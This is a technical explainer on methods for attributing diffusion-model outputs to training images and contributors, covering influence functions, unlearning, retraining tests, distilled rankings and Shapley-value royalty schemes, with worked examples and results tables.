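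Attribution scores can also identify groups of training images that affect the output. Liu and colleagues found that removing the top-ranked images changed the composition, style or content of the regenerated pictures, while removing the same number at random left the pictures nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

Influence therefore seems to shift from individual images to groups of images as datasets grow, instead of disappearing. How large a group must be to have a noticeable effect depends on what else is in the training set. An artist with an unusual style might still affect a large model, but probably less so if thousands of others closely imitate that style. Dai and Gifford treated each artist as a source in some ensembles, so even a whole portfolio can have a very small effect.

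### Sensitivity of the score function and the picture

Scarvelis and Solomon study how a change in the training data would change the score function, and therefore the generated image, without using the network's weights. The score function is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, so at each noisy image it points in the direction that makes the image more probable. It equals the predicted noise, rescaled and with the opposite sign.

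Let $p$ be the density of the noisy training images and $q$ the density of some other images with the same amount of noise added. If those images make up a share $\eta$ of the training data, the combined density is $(1-\eta)p + \eta q$. The derivative of its logarithm with respect to $\eta$, at $\eta = 0$, is $q/p - 1$. Taking the gradient with respect to the noisy image $z$ gives the change in the score:

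$$g(z) = \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,\big(s_q(z) - s_p(z)\big),$$

where $s_p$ and $s_q$ are the score functions of the two densities. To estimate the effect of removing images, one reverses the sign.

The formula needs only the images to add or remove and a trained model whose score function and derivatives one can compute. It doesn't need a Hessian or access to the original training data. To find how the final picture changes, Scarvelis and Solomon track the change through the sampling process, adding the direct effect of the new score at each step to the changes carried forward from earlier steps. This takes a similar amount of computation to generating a picture and calculating its log-probability.

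The estimate is still linear, so it can be inaccurate for larger changes. Suppose all the training data are at 0, the new data are at 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. At $z = 2$, the ratio $q/p$ is about 7.4 and the scores differ by 2, so $g$ is about 14.8. If the new data make up 10% of the total, the predicted change in the score is 1.48, but the actual change is 0.90.

To test the method on images, Scarvelis and Solomon added a new group of images, with a total weight of 10%, to the training data. They added typeset characters to handwritten digits, and photographs resembling "a photo of an old man" to a set of celebrity faces. They compared the predicted change in each generated picture with the actual change from the same starting noise. The table shows the median correlations, alongside a baseline that matches the model's pictures to images in the new training data.

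| Experiment | Sensitivity formula | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, retrained from scratch | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Digits, retrained from scratch | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Faces, fine-tuned on the new images | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Digits, fine-tuned on the new images | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The method predicts a visible change in the picture, which is closer to what an artist would ask about than a change in the loss. But the experiments added large, distinctive groups of images and didn't test removing images or ranking individual ones. The formula also describes the ideal score function for a given set of data, and a real network only approximates that function. In a test with artificial data, the network's sensitivities came closer to the exact ones as its training loss fell.

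### Responses over the course of generation

Zhang and colleagues argue that a single number per training image doesn't show when and how the image matters. Their method, CADT, examines one feature of a picture at a time, such as its style. It runs the trained model twice on the same noisy image, once with a prompt that includes the feature and once with a reference prompt that differs only in that feature. It defines the response to the feature as the difference between the network's internal activations in the two runs.

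For the generated picture and every training image, CADT records the strength of the response and how its direction changes between timesteps. It then ranks the training images by how closely their records match the picture's, giving less weight to patterns that are common across the training set. Only the prompt changes, while the training data and the model stay the same, although Zhang and colleagues call these responses counterfactual.

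They evaluate the method by precision, the share of top-ranked images that have the chosen feature. They don't use the LDS because it requires retraining many models and may miss the influence of a common feature. For example, if 500 training images are watercolours and 100 are enough to learn the style, training on a random half of the images, with about 250 watercolours, will produce nearly the same result as training on the full set.

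Zhang and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-100 using only broad labels, then looked for training images from the same narrower category as each generated image. CADT's top five images came from the correct intermediate category 50.6% of the time and the correct fine category 21.7% of the time, compared with 45.3% and 18.5% for D-TRAK. In a simpler test with coloured shapes, the top-ranked image had the correct feature 91% of the time on average.

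High precision shows that a method finds images with the right feature, but not that the model learned the feature from those images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing an image's record from the comparison is not the same as retraining without the image. In a separate retraining experiment on ArtBench-2, removing the images that CADT ranked highest shifted the distribution of retrained models more than removing the same number at random.

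Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model can behave differently on photographs with equal scores. For 12 pairs of butterfly photographs with nearly equal Concept-TRAK scores for the same generated picture, they compared the model's internal responses to the two photographs during denoising. The median distance between the responses was 0.656, compared with 0.451 for the same photograph with different noise. The model therefore processed the paired photographs differently, but they didn't retrain it without either one, so removing either one could still have the same effect.

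## Tests that remove the images ranked most influential

An illustrator who wants to know which works influenced a generated picture will probably read only the top of a ranking. Removing the top-ranked images and retraining the model from scratch tests that part of the ranking directly.

Removing any set of images will change the output somewhat, so the test needs a control. The usual control removes the same number of images at random, but this is easy to beat on a small dataset. CIFAR-2 holds 2,500 cars and 2,500 horses, so removing 1,000 horses takes away 40% of the horses, while removing 1,000 random images takes away about 20%. A method could therefore beat the random control on a generated horse just by recognising horses. A stricter control removes the training images that look most like the generated image, according to their pixels or the features of a network such as CLIP. If a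 method can't beat this control, the images it finds are no more useful than those a visual search would find.

Experimenters usually measure the diffusion loss on the original picture, or the pixel distance and CLIP similarity between that picture and a regenerated one. These measures can disagree. Suppose the original picture shows boats in a harbour. If the new model draws every boat a little further left, the pixel distance may be large while the CLIP similarity stays close to 1. If it replaces the boats with sheds of the same size and colour, the pixel distance may be small and the CLIP similarity low. The loss is calculated without a regenerated picture, and Lin and colleagues found that it is only weakly related to changes in pixels.

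A successful removal test shows that a short list contains images the model needed for the picture, but not that the scores have the right size or that the rest of the ranking is correct. In the earlier six-image example, removing A and B would give the same result for every method that ranked those two highest, even one that put the other four in reverse order or gave A and B scores of 500 and 300 instead of 5 and 3.

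### K-FAC influence and D-TRAK on small datasets

For each of 60 generated pictures, Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 highest-ranked training images, retrained the model, and regenerated the picture. The table gives the median results for TRAK and D-TRAK.

| Training set | Pixel distance, TRAK | Pixel distance, D-TRAK | CLIP similarity, TRAK | CLIP similarity, D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
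| CIFAR-2 | 5.90 | 8.97 | 0.943 | 0.881 |
| CelebA | 11.02 | 15.07 | 0.942 | 0.896 |
| ArtBench-2 | 168.37 | 187.61 | 0.840 | 0.769 |

The ArtBench-2 distances are between compressed codes instead of pixels, so they aren't comparable with the others. Removing D-TRAK's choices changed the pictures more on all three datasets and by both measures. D-TRAK scores don't estimate any actual change, so the method picks influential images without predicting their effects. The lists were long, though, each covering a fifth of a 5,000-image training set.

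Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested K-FAC influence with shorter lists, removing the top 2% or 10% of the training images (100 or 500 images for CIFAR-2 and 1,000 or 5,000 for CIFAR-10). Removing the images that K-FAC influence ranked highest consistently raised the loss on the generated picture more than removing those ranked highest by the baseline methods. They used only five generated pictures per setting and reported the loss, so the result gives little evidence of how different the regenerated pictures would look.

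K-FAC scores mispredicted the changes in the random-half experiments. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore conclude that influence functions can help people explore a model and curate its data, but need more work before anyone uses them where the scores must be accurate, as in copyright cases.

### Forgetting the generated picture

Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a particular example. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) make the model unlearn the generated picture, as though it had been a training image, and then check which training images the model has become worse at denoising. They do this because unlearning every training image separately and checking the generated picture each time would take far too long.

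Simply raising the loss on the picture would damage the model's knowledge of everything else. The method therefore adds a penalty for moving the weights in directions that matter to the training data:

$$-\ell(\theta, \hat x) + \frac{N}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Here $\hat x$ is the generated picture, $\theta_0$ the trained weights, $N$ the number of training images, and $F$ the Fisher information matrix, which stands in for the Hessian. One step of Newton's method, with step size $\alpha$, gives

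$$\theta_{-\hat x} = \theta_0 + \frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta_0,\hat x).$$

The score of training image $x_k$ is the rise in its loss, $\ell(\theta_{-\hat x}, x_k) - \ell(\theta_0, x_k)$.

For a small step, this is the influence score again. The change in a loss is approximately its gradient times the change in the weights, so

$$\ell(\theta_{-\hat x}, x_k) - \ell(\theta_0, x_k) \approx \frac{\alpha}{N}\nabla\ell(x_k)^\top F^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\nabla\ell(\hat x)^\top F^{-1}\nabla\ell(x_k).$$

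The two sides are equal because $F^{-1}$ is symmetric, so swapping the vectors on either side of it doesn't change the product. The right side is the influence of $x_k$ on the loss of the generated picture, with $F$ in place of the Hessian and an extra factor $\alpha$ that doesn't affect the ranking.

In the five-number example, with a mean of 4 and a query at 9, the query's gradient is −5. Unlearning the query with $\alpha = 1$ moves the model from 4 to 3. This raises the loss on the training number 10 by 6.5, from 18 to 24.5. By the influence formula, removing 10 should raise the loss on the query by 6.0. The extra 0.5 comes from the curvature of the loss, which the unlearning score includes because it uses the loss measured after the step. The unlearning score is higher by the same 0.5 for all five numbers, so both methods rank them identically. Removing 10 actually raises the query's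 loss by 8.625, so both scores underestimate the effect.

Unlearning needs one short optimisation and then many forward passes through the network to measure the training losses. This avoids computing gradients for individual training images, but all of the forward passes must be repeated for each new picture.

### Retraining on MS-COCO

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a latent diffusion model trained on MS-COCO, a set of 118,287 captioned photographs of everyday scenes. They removed images directly instead of using the linear datamodeling score because summing scores assumes that the images' effects add up, and they didn't expect this to hold for unlearning or visual similarity. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 images ranked most influential and trained a new model from scratch each time, for a total of 330 models per attribution method.

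In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025), the same team improved the unlearning step by replacing a Fisher matrix that kept only the diagonal entries with the eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC approximation, EK-FAC. The table includes both versions, with losses in thousandths and squared pixel errors in hundredths. DINO is a network that learned visual features from unlabelled images.

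| How they chose the images | Rise in loss, 500 removed | Rise in loss, 4,000 removed | Pixel error, 4,000 removed | CLIP similarity, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.79 |
| Similar pixels | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 0.77 |
| Similar CLIP features | 4.2 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 0.68 |
| Similar DINO features | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 0.75 |
| Journey-TRAK | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 0.75 |
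| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 0.64 |
| Unlearning, diagonal matrix | 5.6 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 0.64 |
| Unlearning, EK-FAC | 5.8 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 0.58 |

Removing random images raised the loss by 3.5, whether 500 or 4,000 were removed. Most of that rise probably comes from retraining itself, because the original model generated the picture and fits it unusually well. Removing the images ranked most influential by unlearning with EK-FAC raised the loss by 2.3 more than random removal for 500 images, and by 7.2 more for 4,000. Removing eight times as many images had about three times the effect, which is expected if the ranking put the most influential images first.

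The original unlearning method and D-TRAK are indistinguishable on loss, since their difference is smaller than the standard errors of about 0.3. They also tie on CLIP similarity, but removing the images D-TRAK ranked most influential changed the pixels much more. With EK-FAC, unlearning does better than D-TRAK on loss and CLIP similarity and about as well on pixel change.

The look-alike control is harder to beat than the random one. With 4,000 images removed, selecting them by DINO similarity raised the loss more than selecting them by TRAK, although TRAK averaged its scores over 20 trained models. DINO also reduced the CLIP similarity slightly more than D-TRAK or the original unlearning method. Removing thousands of similar photographs may leave too few examples of the picture's subject, so the new model draws something else. With only 500 images removed, TRAK raised the loss more than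 DINO, so the order of the methods can depend on how many images are removed.

Unlearning worked only with the penalty on the weights. Without it, ten steps of gradient ascent produced lists no better than random ones. Changing only the attention weights that connect the text to the image also helped. With 4,000 images removed, the loss rose by 9.8, compared with 8.4 when unlearning changed every weight.

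### Mirrored unlearning with a stopping rule

*Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* introduced MUCS, which replaces the Fisher penalty with actual training data. While the model unlearns the generated picture, it continues to train on ordinary batches. The weights minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(\theta,x)\big] - 0.2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\ell(\theta,\hat x),\,\ell_{\text{null}})\big],$$

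where $\ell_{\text{null}}$ is the average loss of an untrained network. The cap removes any reward for making the model worse on the picture than an untrained network would be. Unlearning stops when the picture's loss reaches about 95% of that value, so pictures that are harder to forget get more steps.

MUCS then compares the losses of the unlearned and original models on each training image. If these are $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$, the score is the average of

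$$\frac{\ell_2-\ell_1}{|\ell_2|+|\ell_1|+0.001}$$

over 100 combinations of noise level and noise sample, which are the same for both models and all training images. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09. The noise levels come from the schedule used for generation, minus the last 30%, which mostly affects fine detail.

Dividing by the losses means the score no longer corresponds to the influence formula. In the five-number example, unlearning the query raises the loss on 10 from 18 to 24.5, for a score of 0.15. The loss on 4 rises only from 0 to 0.5, but its score is almost 1, the highest possible. The influence formula gives 10 the highest score and 4 a score of zero. Few training images in a diffusion model will have a loss so close to zero, so the distortion should be milder there. But a MUCS score still measures a relative change in a training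 loss and doesn't estimate the effect of leaving the image out.

### Score discrepancy

Liu and colleagues start from a different target in their method TID, short for Training-data Influence via score Discrepancy. Because a diffusion model follows its score function to generate a picture, TID's target is the change in that function around the generated picture when the model trains without image $x_i$:

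$$\tau(x_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,n}\left\| s_\theta(\hat x_{\sigma,n}) - s_{\theta\setminus i}(\hat x_{\sigma,n}) \right\|^2.$$

Here $\hat x_{\sigma,n}$ is the generated picture with noise $n$ at level $\sigma$, and $s_\theta$ and $s_{\theta\setminus i}$ are the score functions learned with and without image $i$. For a model that predicts noise, this is the squared change that DAS estimates, with an extra weight for each noise level. Because it is defined through the score function, it also applies to models that predict the clean image or the direction from noise to image.

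Because no one can retrain for every image, TID approximates the change with gradients:

$$\tau_i \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(\sum_l \hat g_{l,j}(\hat x)^\top G_l^{-1}\,\hat g_{l,j}(x_i)\Big)^2.$$

$\hat g_{l,j}$ is the gradient of the sum of the network's outputs with respect to the weights of layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and $G_l$ is the K-FAC matrix for that layer. Each $j$ is a pair of one noise level and one noise sample. The generated picture and every training image share the same pairs. Liu and colleagues used $M = 32$.

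Squaring before averaging keeps effects that would otherwise cancel. If the inner product is 1 at one noise level and −1 at another, the average is 0, but the average of the squares is 1. Squaring also removes the sign, so TID, like DAS, can't mark an image as harmful.

TID's final formula omits two parts of the target, the noise-level weights and the residual. For the models in these experiments, which predict the clean image, the target weights each noise level by $1/\sigma^4$. The sampler's noise levels run from 80 down to 0.002, so the weights would span more than 18 orders of magnitude and the lowest levels would dominate the result. The residual measures how badly the model fits a training image. In the five-number example, the output's gradient is 1 for every number, so without the residual all five would have the same score. In a large network, gradients point in different directions,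 and TID relies on those differences.

The earlier CIFAR-10 ablations also help explain TID's lead over D-TRAK. TID still scored 0.814 when it used D-TRAK's function, the squared size of the output, but D-TRAK scored only 0.671 in the same test. Most of the difference must therefore come from the other choices, such as shared noise, normalisation and using K-FAC instead of random projection.

### Pooled lists on three datasets

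To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues used the pooled design from the MUCS study, with lists of the top 2% for 20 pictures. They retrained with the same training seed and repeated the test six times per dataset. The table uses the same score as the ablations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation from random removal.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
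| DINO similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |

TID's lead over MUCS is clear on ArtBench-10, where the standard errors are about 0.01. On CIFAR-10 and MS-COCO, the standard errors are about 0.02 to 0.03, and the two methods are too close to separate with confidence. On ArtBench-10, removing the images that TID ranked most influential lowered the average similarity between the original and regenerated pictures by 19.3%, compared with 16.4% for MUCS and 2% to 3% for random removal.

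On MS-COCO, most of the specialised methods were hardly better than a visual search. On CLIP similarity alone, removing images with similar DINO or CLIP features scored 0.811 and 0.799 respectively, ahead of TID at 0.788. This matches Wang and colleagues' finding that removing visually similar images can strongly affect a generated image's content.

The visual searches also removed fewer images, because their lists for different pictures overlapped more. On ArtBench-10, CLIP similarity removed 10,349 images, TID removed 14,231 and the random control removed 16,589. The comparison therefore somewhat understates how well visual similarity works, and slightly understates how well all the methods work relative to the random control.

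Pooling reduces the number of retrained models per method and dataset from 330 to six. On CIFAR-10, however, TID's lists contained 15,419 different images, and each picture's list of 1,000 made up only 6.5% of them. The results are therefore good evidence that the lists together contain influential images, but weaker evidence that each list belongs to the right picture.

### Below the top of the list

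Liu and colleagues also compared the highest- and lowest-ranked images for one picture from each dataset. The methods often ranked similar images highest. For a generated skateboarder, all of them, including the visual searches, put photographs of skateboarding at the top. But in the removal tests on the other datasets, removing the images that the visual searches ranked highest had much less effect. Plausible images at the top of a list are therefore poor evidence that a method works.

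The bottom of the rankings differed more. For a generated car, the training images that DAS ranked lowest still included cars, along with boats and aircraft. TID tended to rank images with little visual content last, such as objects on a white background. A removal test can't determine which ordering is better, because all these images stay in the training set. The lower ranks may well be less accurate, as Basu and colleagues found for a small classifier.

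Longer lists don't solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues lengthened the list for each picture from 1% to 5% of the training set, the result for a faster version of TID on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.784 to 0.938. But 20 random lists of 5% would together cover about 64% of the training set, leaving only about 36% for retraining.

### Turning a slow ranking into a search

Unlearning with EK-FAC takes 2.28 hours per picture on one A100 processor, while generating the picture takes 21.5 seconds. D-TRAK takes 46.7 seconds but stores 30 gigabytes of gradients, more than the 19 gigabytes of training images. Wang and colleagues in *Fast Data Attribution* train a small network to imitate the slow ranking (distillation) so that attribution is faster.

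They generated 5,000 pictures and found the 10,000 training images closest to each in DINO features. They then ranked these candidates by unlearning with EK-FAC, which gave them 50 million examples for training a small network. The network learned to turn DINO and CLIP text features into embeddings, or lists of numbers, so that influential images have embeddings similar to that of the generated picture. For a new picture, one computes its embedding and searches the training set for the closest ones. This takes 18.7 milliseconds and 354 megabytes of storage.

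Wang and colleagues then repeated the MS-COCO removal test. With 4,000 images removed, the loss rose by 8.02 thousandths with the untuned features, 9.35 with the new embeddings and 10.70 with the slow method. Distillation recovered about half of the slow method's advantage over the untuned features on loss, but only about a quarter on pixel error.

The choice of candidates limits what the embeddings can learn. The slow method scored only the 10,000 images that looked most like each picture, and training treated a sample of the others as the least influential. If an illustrator's portraits affected the brushwork in a generated picture of a harbour, they might look too different from it to be among the candidates, and the embeddings would then learn to rank them last.

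Liu and colleagues avoid this shortlist in TIDE, the distilled version of TID. TID scores every pair in each batch of 128 training images, and TIDE learns to reproduce the rankings from the diffusion model's internal activations. The training objective gives the top ranks the most weight, so confusing ranks 1 and 2 counts over a thousand times as much as confusing ranks 100 and 101. For generated images, TIDE's rankings of the whole training set still correlated with TID's at 0.86 to 0.89.

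In the pooled removal test, TIDE scored 0.858 on CIFAR-10, 0.850 on ArtBench-10 and 0.748 on MS-COCO. It did about as well as TID on CIFAR-10 and somewhat worse on the other two. Preparing TIDE took between 3.8 and 10 hours on an H100, after which it could attribute an image in milliseconds. TID has to recompute the training gradients for each new set of images, because storing them for CIFAR-10 would take about a petabyte. TIDE has to be distilled again for each new model or dataset.

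Both distilled methods learn the order of the training images but discard the size of the scores, so their embeddings can't show whether a generated image depends heavily on ten training images or slightly on ten thousand.

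## Retraining tests for artists, brands and other contributors

An illustrator may care less about single pictures than about what a whole portfolio contributed to a model, and a company that shares revenue with artists needs one number per artist. To measure a contributor's effect directly, researchers retrain the model without any of that contributor's images. If there are only a few contributors, they can train a model for every combination of contributors.

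### Every combination of four owners

Wang and colleagues tested their royalty scheme, which pays owners in proportion to their Shapley values. They set aside the paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt in WikiArt, a collection of about 80,000 artworks, and trained a base model on the rest. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on combinations of the four artists' paintings. Four artists make 16 combinations, and the base model covers the one with no artists, so computing exact Shapley values takes 15 fine-tuning runs. A parallel test used logos of Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google.

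To estimate the scheme's utility, the log-probability of generating a given picture $x$, Wang and colleagues ran 20 random denoising sequences, stopped each one step before the end, and averaged the probability that the last step would produce $x$:

$$p(x) \approx \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} p\big(x \mid x_1^{(i)}\big).$$

The last step adds very little noise, so this probability falls steeply as the almost finished picture $x_1$ gets further from $x$. If two sequences ended at squared distances of 100 and 110, in units of twice the last step's variance, the closer one would count about 22,000 times as much. The estimate therefore depends largely on how closely the closest of the 20 random pictures resembles the target.

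The results were as expected. For both original paintings and generated imitations, the largest share went to the artist whose style the picture had. In a test with four groups of CIFAR-100 images, the aquarium fish group got the largest share for pictures of aquarium fish, followed by other fish, aquatic mammals and furniture. A search for similar images would probably have given the same order, so these tests don't show that retraining found anything such a search would miss.

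When the target was a Coca-Cola or DHL logo, which none of the four owners had supplied, the shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues consider this the right outcome because no owner gets a disproportionate payment. But shares don't show how large the underlying values are. Four owners with values of 0.01 each would receive 25% each, as they would with values of 10, so owners whose logos barely mattered would still divide all the money.

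The scheme can also set the developer's share by adding the developer as a player without whom every combination has a utility of zero. In the earlier example with three artists, the developer's Shapley value would be the average utility of the artists who joined before the developer. That utility averages 0 with no artists, 50 with one, 83.3 with two and 100 with all three. The developer would receive the mean of these four figures, 58.3 of the 100, leaving 41.7 for the artists. In the experiments, the developer also received much more than any owner.

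Wang and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a few owners. For a busy service, they suggest calculating shares for a random sample of pictures and applying the average to the day's revenue, but this doesn't reduce the number of models to train. The number of possible combinations of the 258 post-impressionist artists in ArtBench has 78 digits.

### Adding up the scores of a contributor's images

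For methods that score single images, a shortcut is to add up the scores of all the images a contributor supplied. For influence functions, this follows from the derivation, which treats removing images as a small, linear change.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can fail for a cluster of similar examples.

For example, suppose one weight $\theta$ controls a brushstroke that only one artist uses. Each of the artist's 99 pictures adds a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, which pulls the weight towards 1, and a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$ pulls it towards 0. Training sets the weight to 0.99. Leaving out one picture lowers it by only 0.0001, because the other 98 still pull it towards 1. Adding up the effects of leaving out each picture gives a predicted drop of 0.01, but without any of the artist's pictures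 the weight falls to 0.

Koh and colleagues tested summed influence scores on real data by training logistic regression models on five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the estimates fail by choosing groups whose members shared features, formed clusters or all had large influence in the same direction. The summed scores mostly underestimated the actual effects, often by a lot, but their rank correlation with those effects was between 0.89 and 0.99.

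No theorem guarantees such a good ranking, and Koh and colleagues constructed cases in which the relationship does not hold. In the five-number example, the influence formula predicts that leaving out 10 will move the mean by 1.2 and that leaving out 1 and 2 together will move it by 1.0. The actual shifts are 1.5 and 1.67, so the formula ranks the two removals in the wrong order. Recomputing the curvature on the remaining data fixes both this example and the brushstroke example, and it gave accurate estimates in most of the experiments, but it requires a new matrix inverse for every group.

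Koh and colleagues also scored crowdworkers who had written examples for a language dataset. A worker's influence did not correlate with the number of examples they wrote, which suggests that paying contributors by volume could reward the wrong people. However, the models were all simple ones whose training loss has a single minimum, so the high rank correlations may not carry over to diffusion models.

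### Pruning and fine-tuning in place of retraining

*An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* estimates Shapley values without adding up image scores. Its method, sparsified fine-tuning, still trains a model for each sampled subset of contributors, but makes every run much shorter:

1. Remove the smallest weights from the trained model, and fine-tune what is left on all the data until it works well again.
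2. For each sampled subset of contributors, fine-tune this smaller model on their images for a few hundred steps.
3. Generate images with the result and calculate the utility.
4. Fit Shapley values to the utilities with KernelSHAP.

The study tested this on three models. The first was trained on 10,000 small photographs from 20 CIFAR classes, and each class counted as a contributor because a different person had checked its labels. The second was trained on 895 photographs of 50 celebrities from CelebA-HQ. The third was a LoRA fine-tuned on 5,000 paintings by the 258 ArtBench artists. Pruning cut the celebrity model from 274 million weights to 71 million and roughly halved the other two. Each subset then took 10 to 23 minutes, whereas full retraining took 5 to 19 times as long.

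The shortcut's weakness is that every run starts from weights that have already learned from the contributors it is supposed to leave out, and a few hundred steps may not be enough to remove their influence. The theory bounds the error only for a convex loss and an unlimited number of steps. Pruning seems to make the results more accurate as well as faster to compute. On the CIFAR classes, images from the pruned models were closer to those from fully retrained models, with an average FID of 25.5 between the two sets, compared with 43.1 for fine-tuning without pruning. Two other removal methods, gradient ascent and an influence-based update, badly damaged the images.

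To test the values, the study drew random halves of the contributors, retrained a full model on each half, and calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS) from summed contributor scores. The table gives the LDS in percent. The utilities are the Inception Score for CIFAR-20, diversity for CelebA-HQ and the aesthetic score for ArtBench.

| Scores for contributors | CIFAR-20 | CelebA-HQ | ArtBench |
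|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, summed over images | 7.94 | 3.22 | −8.18 |
| D-TRAK, summed over images | 10.90 | −27.23 | 11.30 |
| Leave-one-out, full retraining | 30.66 | −1.22 | 3.74 |
| Banzhaf, full retraining | 37.11 | 6.79 | 16.19 |
| Shapley, sparsified fine-tuning | 61.48 | 26.34 | 61.44 |
| Shapley, full retraining | 70.58 | 28.58 | 52.30 |

The ArtBench figure for sparsified fine-tuning is uncertain. It is 61.44% in the main results, but the more detailed results list that number for fine-tuning without pruning and 51.61% for the pruned version. Both figures are far above the leave-one-out figure.

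TRAK and D-TRAK score images by their effect on a loss for individual pictures, which may have little to do with the diversity or beauty of the model's output as a whole. Their poor results therefore don't prove that summing is at fault. On ArtBench, ranking artists by the average aesthetic score of their paintings had an LDS of 24.85%, higher than either method's.

The study also removed the 40% of contributors with the highest values and retrained. The Inception Score fell by 23.23% and the diversity of the faces by 7.83%. On ArtBench, removing the top 40% of artists, about 103 people, lowered the aesthetic score by only 1.86%. Ranking artists by the aesthetic score of their paintings produced the next largest drop, 1.27%. The base model could presumably make attractive paintings before fine-tuning, so these artists' work added little. As with single images, a high LDS can reflect a consistent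 ordering of very small differences.

### Whether the LDS suits Shapley values

Shapley values divide the credit for a finished model, and in the three-artist example even the exact values had the worst possible LDS. A low LDS therefore doesn't show that Shapley estimates are inaccurate.

In the table, Shapley values from full retraining scored only 28.58% on CelebA-HQ, barely more than the 26.34% from sparsified fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning shortcut can't be the main reason for the low score. Overlap between celebrities, retraining noise or the limited number of sampled subsets could explain it. The score also depends on how many contributors the test keeps. On ArtBench, the Shapley values from full retraining scored 52.30% when the test kept a random half of the artists, but 23.78% when it kept a random three-quarters.

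The comparison with leave-one-out is also uneven, because leave-one-out scores for 20 contributors come from 21 models, while the Shapley values came from 500 on CIFAR-20 and CelebA-HQ and 1,000 on ArtBench. Each leave-one-out score depends on one retrained model, so an unlucky seed affects it directly. It also measures the effect of removing one contributor while all the others remain, which may not predict much about a subset with half the contributors missing. The LDS gap between leave-one-out and Shapley therefore reflects the number of models and seed noise as well as the difference between the two definitions.

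The Banzhaf results suggest that estimation error has a large effect on the scores. When each contributor has a 50% chance of joining a subset, Banzhaf values predict the subset's utility with the lowest mean squared error of any additive scores. Most such subsets contain about half the contributors, so exact Banzhaf values should predict the utility of random halves about as well as any additive scores can. But on CIFAR-20, the estimated Banzhaf values scored 37.11%, while the Shapley estimates scored 70.58%. The most likely explanation is that the Banzhaf estimates were noisier.

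The LDS is a fair test for predicting how a model would do without a random half of its contributors. Comparing the fast estimates with values from full retraining is a better test for dividing money by Shapley value. *An Efficient Framework* also includes this check, and the correlation between the two sets of values tended to rise with more fine-tuning steps.

### Changing the prompts in place of the data

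SurrogateSHAP, from Lu and colleagues, avoids training on subsets altogether. It applies to models whose prompts name the contributor, such as "a Post-Impressionist painting by" followed by an artist's name. To estimate the utility of a subset $S$, it generates pictures with the full model but uses only the prompts of the contributors in $S$, in proportion to how often they occur in the training data:

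$$\hat v(S) = F\Big(\sum_{y \in Y_S} \pi_S(y)\; p_\theta(x \mid y)\Big).$$

$F$ is the utility, $Y_S$ is the set of prompts that belong to $S$, $\pi_S(y)$ is the share of each prompt, and $p_\theta(x \mid y)$ is the full model's distribution of pictures for prompt $y$. A model trained only on $S$ would have its own distribution in place of $p_\theta$. Lu and colleagues then use their fitted trees to compute Shapley values from the estimated utilities.

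The method assumes that the pictures for a given prompt stay nearly the same when the model trains without the other contributors. If the pictures move by at most $\varepsilon$ in a space of image features, and the utility changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement, then the error in the utility is at most $L\varepsilon$. The bound doesn't show that $\varepsilon$ is small, so it is useful only if the assumption holds.

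SurrogateSHAP therefore misses the effect of one artist's images on pictures made from other prompts. Suppose artists A and B share a style, the utility is average picture quality, and the full model scores 8 when prompted with either name. If B supplied too few paintings to teach the style alone, a model trained without A's images might score only 5 on B's prompts, 3 points lower. SurrogateSHAP would still use the full model for B's prompts, so it would predict a score of 8 and give A no credit for those 3 points.

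Lu and colleagues tested the assumption by training a model on each of 100 subsets per dataset. As the reference, they fully retrained models for the CIFAR classes, fully fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for ArtBench, and used LoRA to fine-tune FLUX.1, a model with 12 billion weights, on product photographs from 100 fashion brands. They also trained each model again with a different seed to measure retraining noise, which the table compares with the errors. Picture drift is a perceptual distance between pictures made from the same prompt and starting noise. Utility error is a root-mean-square error divided by the range of utilities.

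| Measure and comparison | CIFAR-20 | ArtBench | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture drift, two training seeds | 0.098 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Picture drift, SurrogateSHAP | 0.108 | 0.458 | 0.301 |
| Utility error, two training seeds | 0.053 | 0.082 | 0.116 |
| Utility error, SurrogateSHAP | 0.071 | 0.124 | 0.265 |
| Utility error, sparsified fine-tuning | 0.150 | 0.166 | 0.296 |

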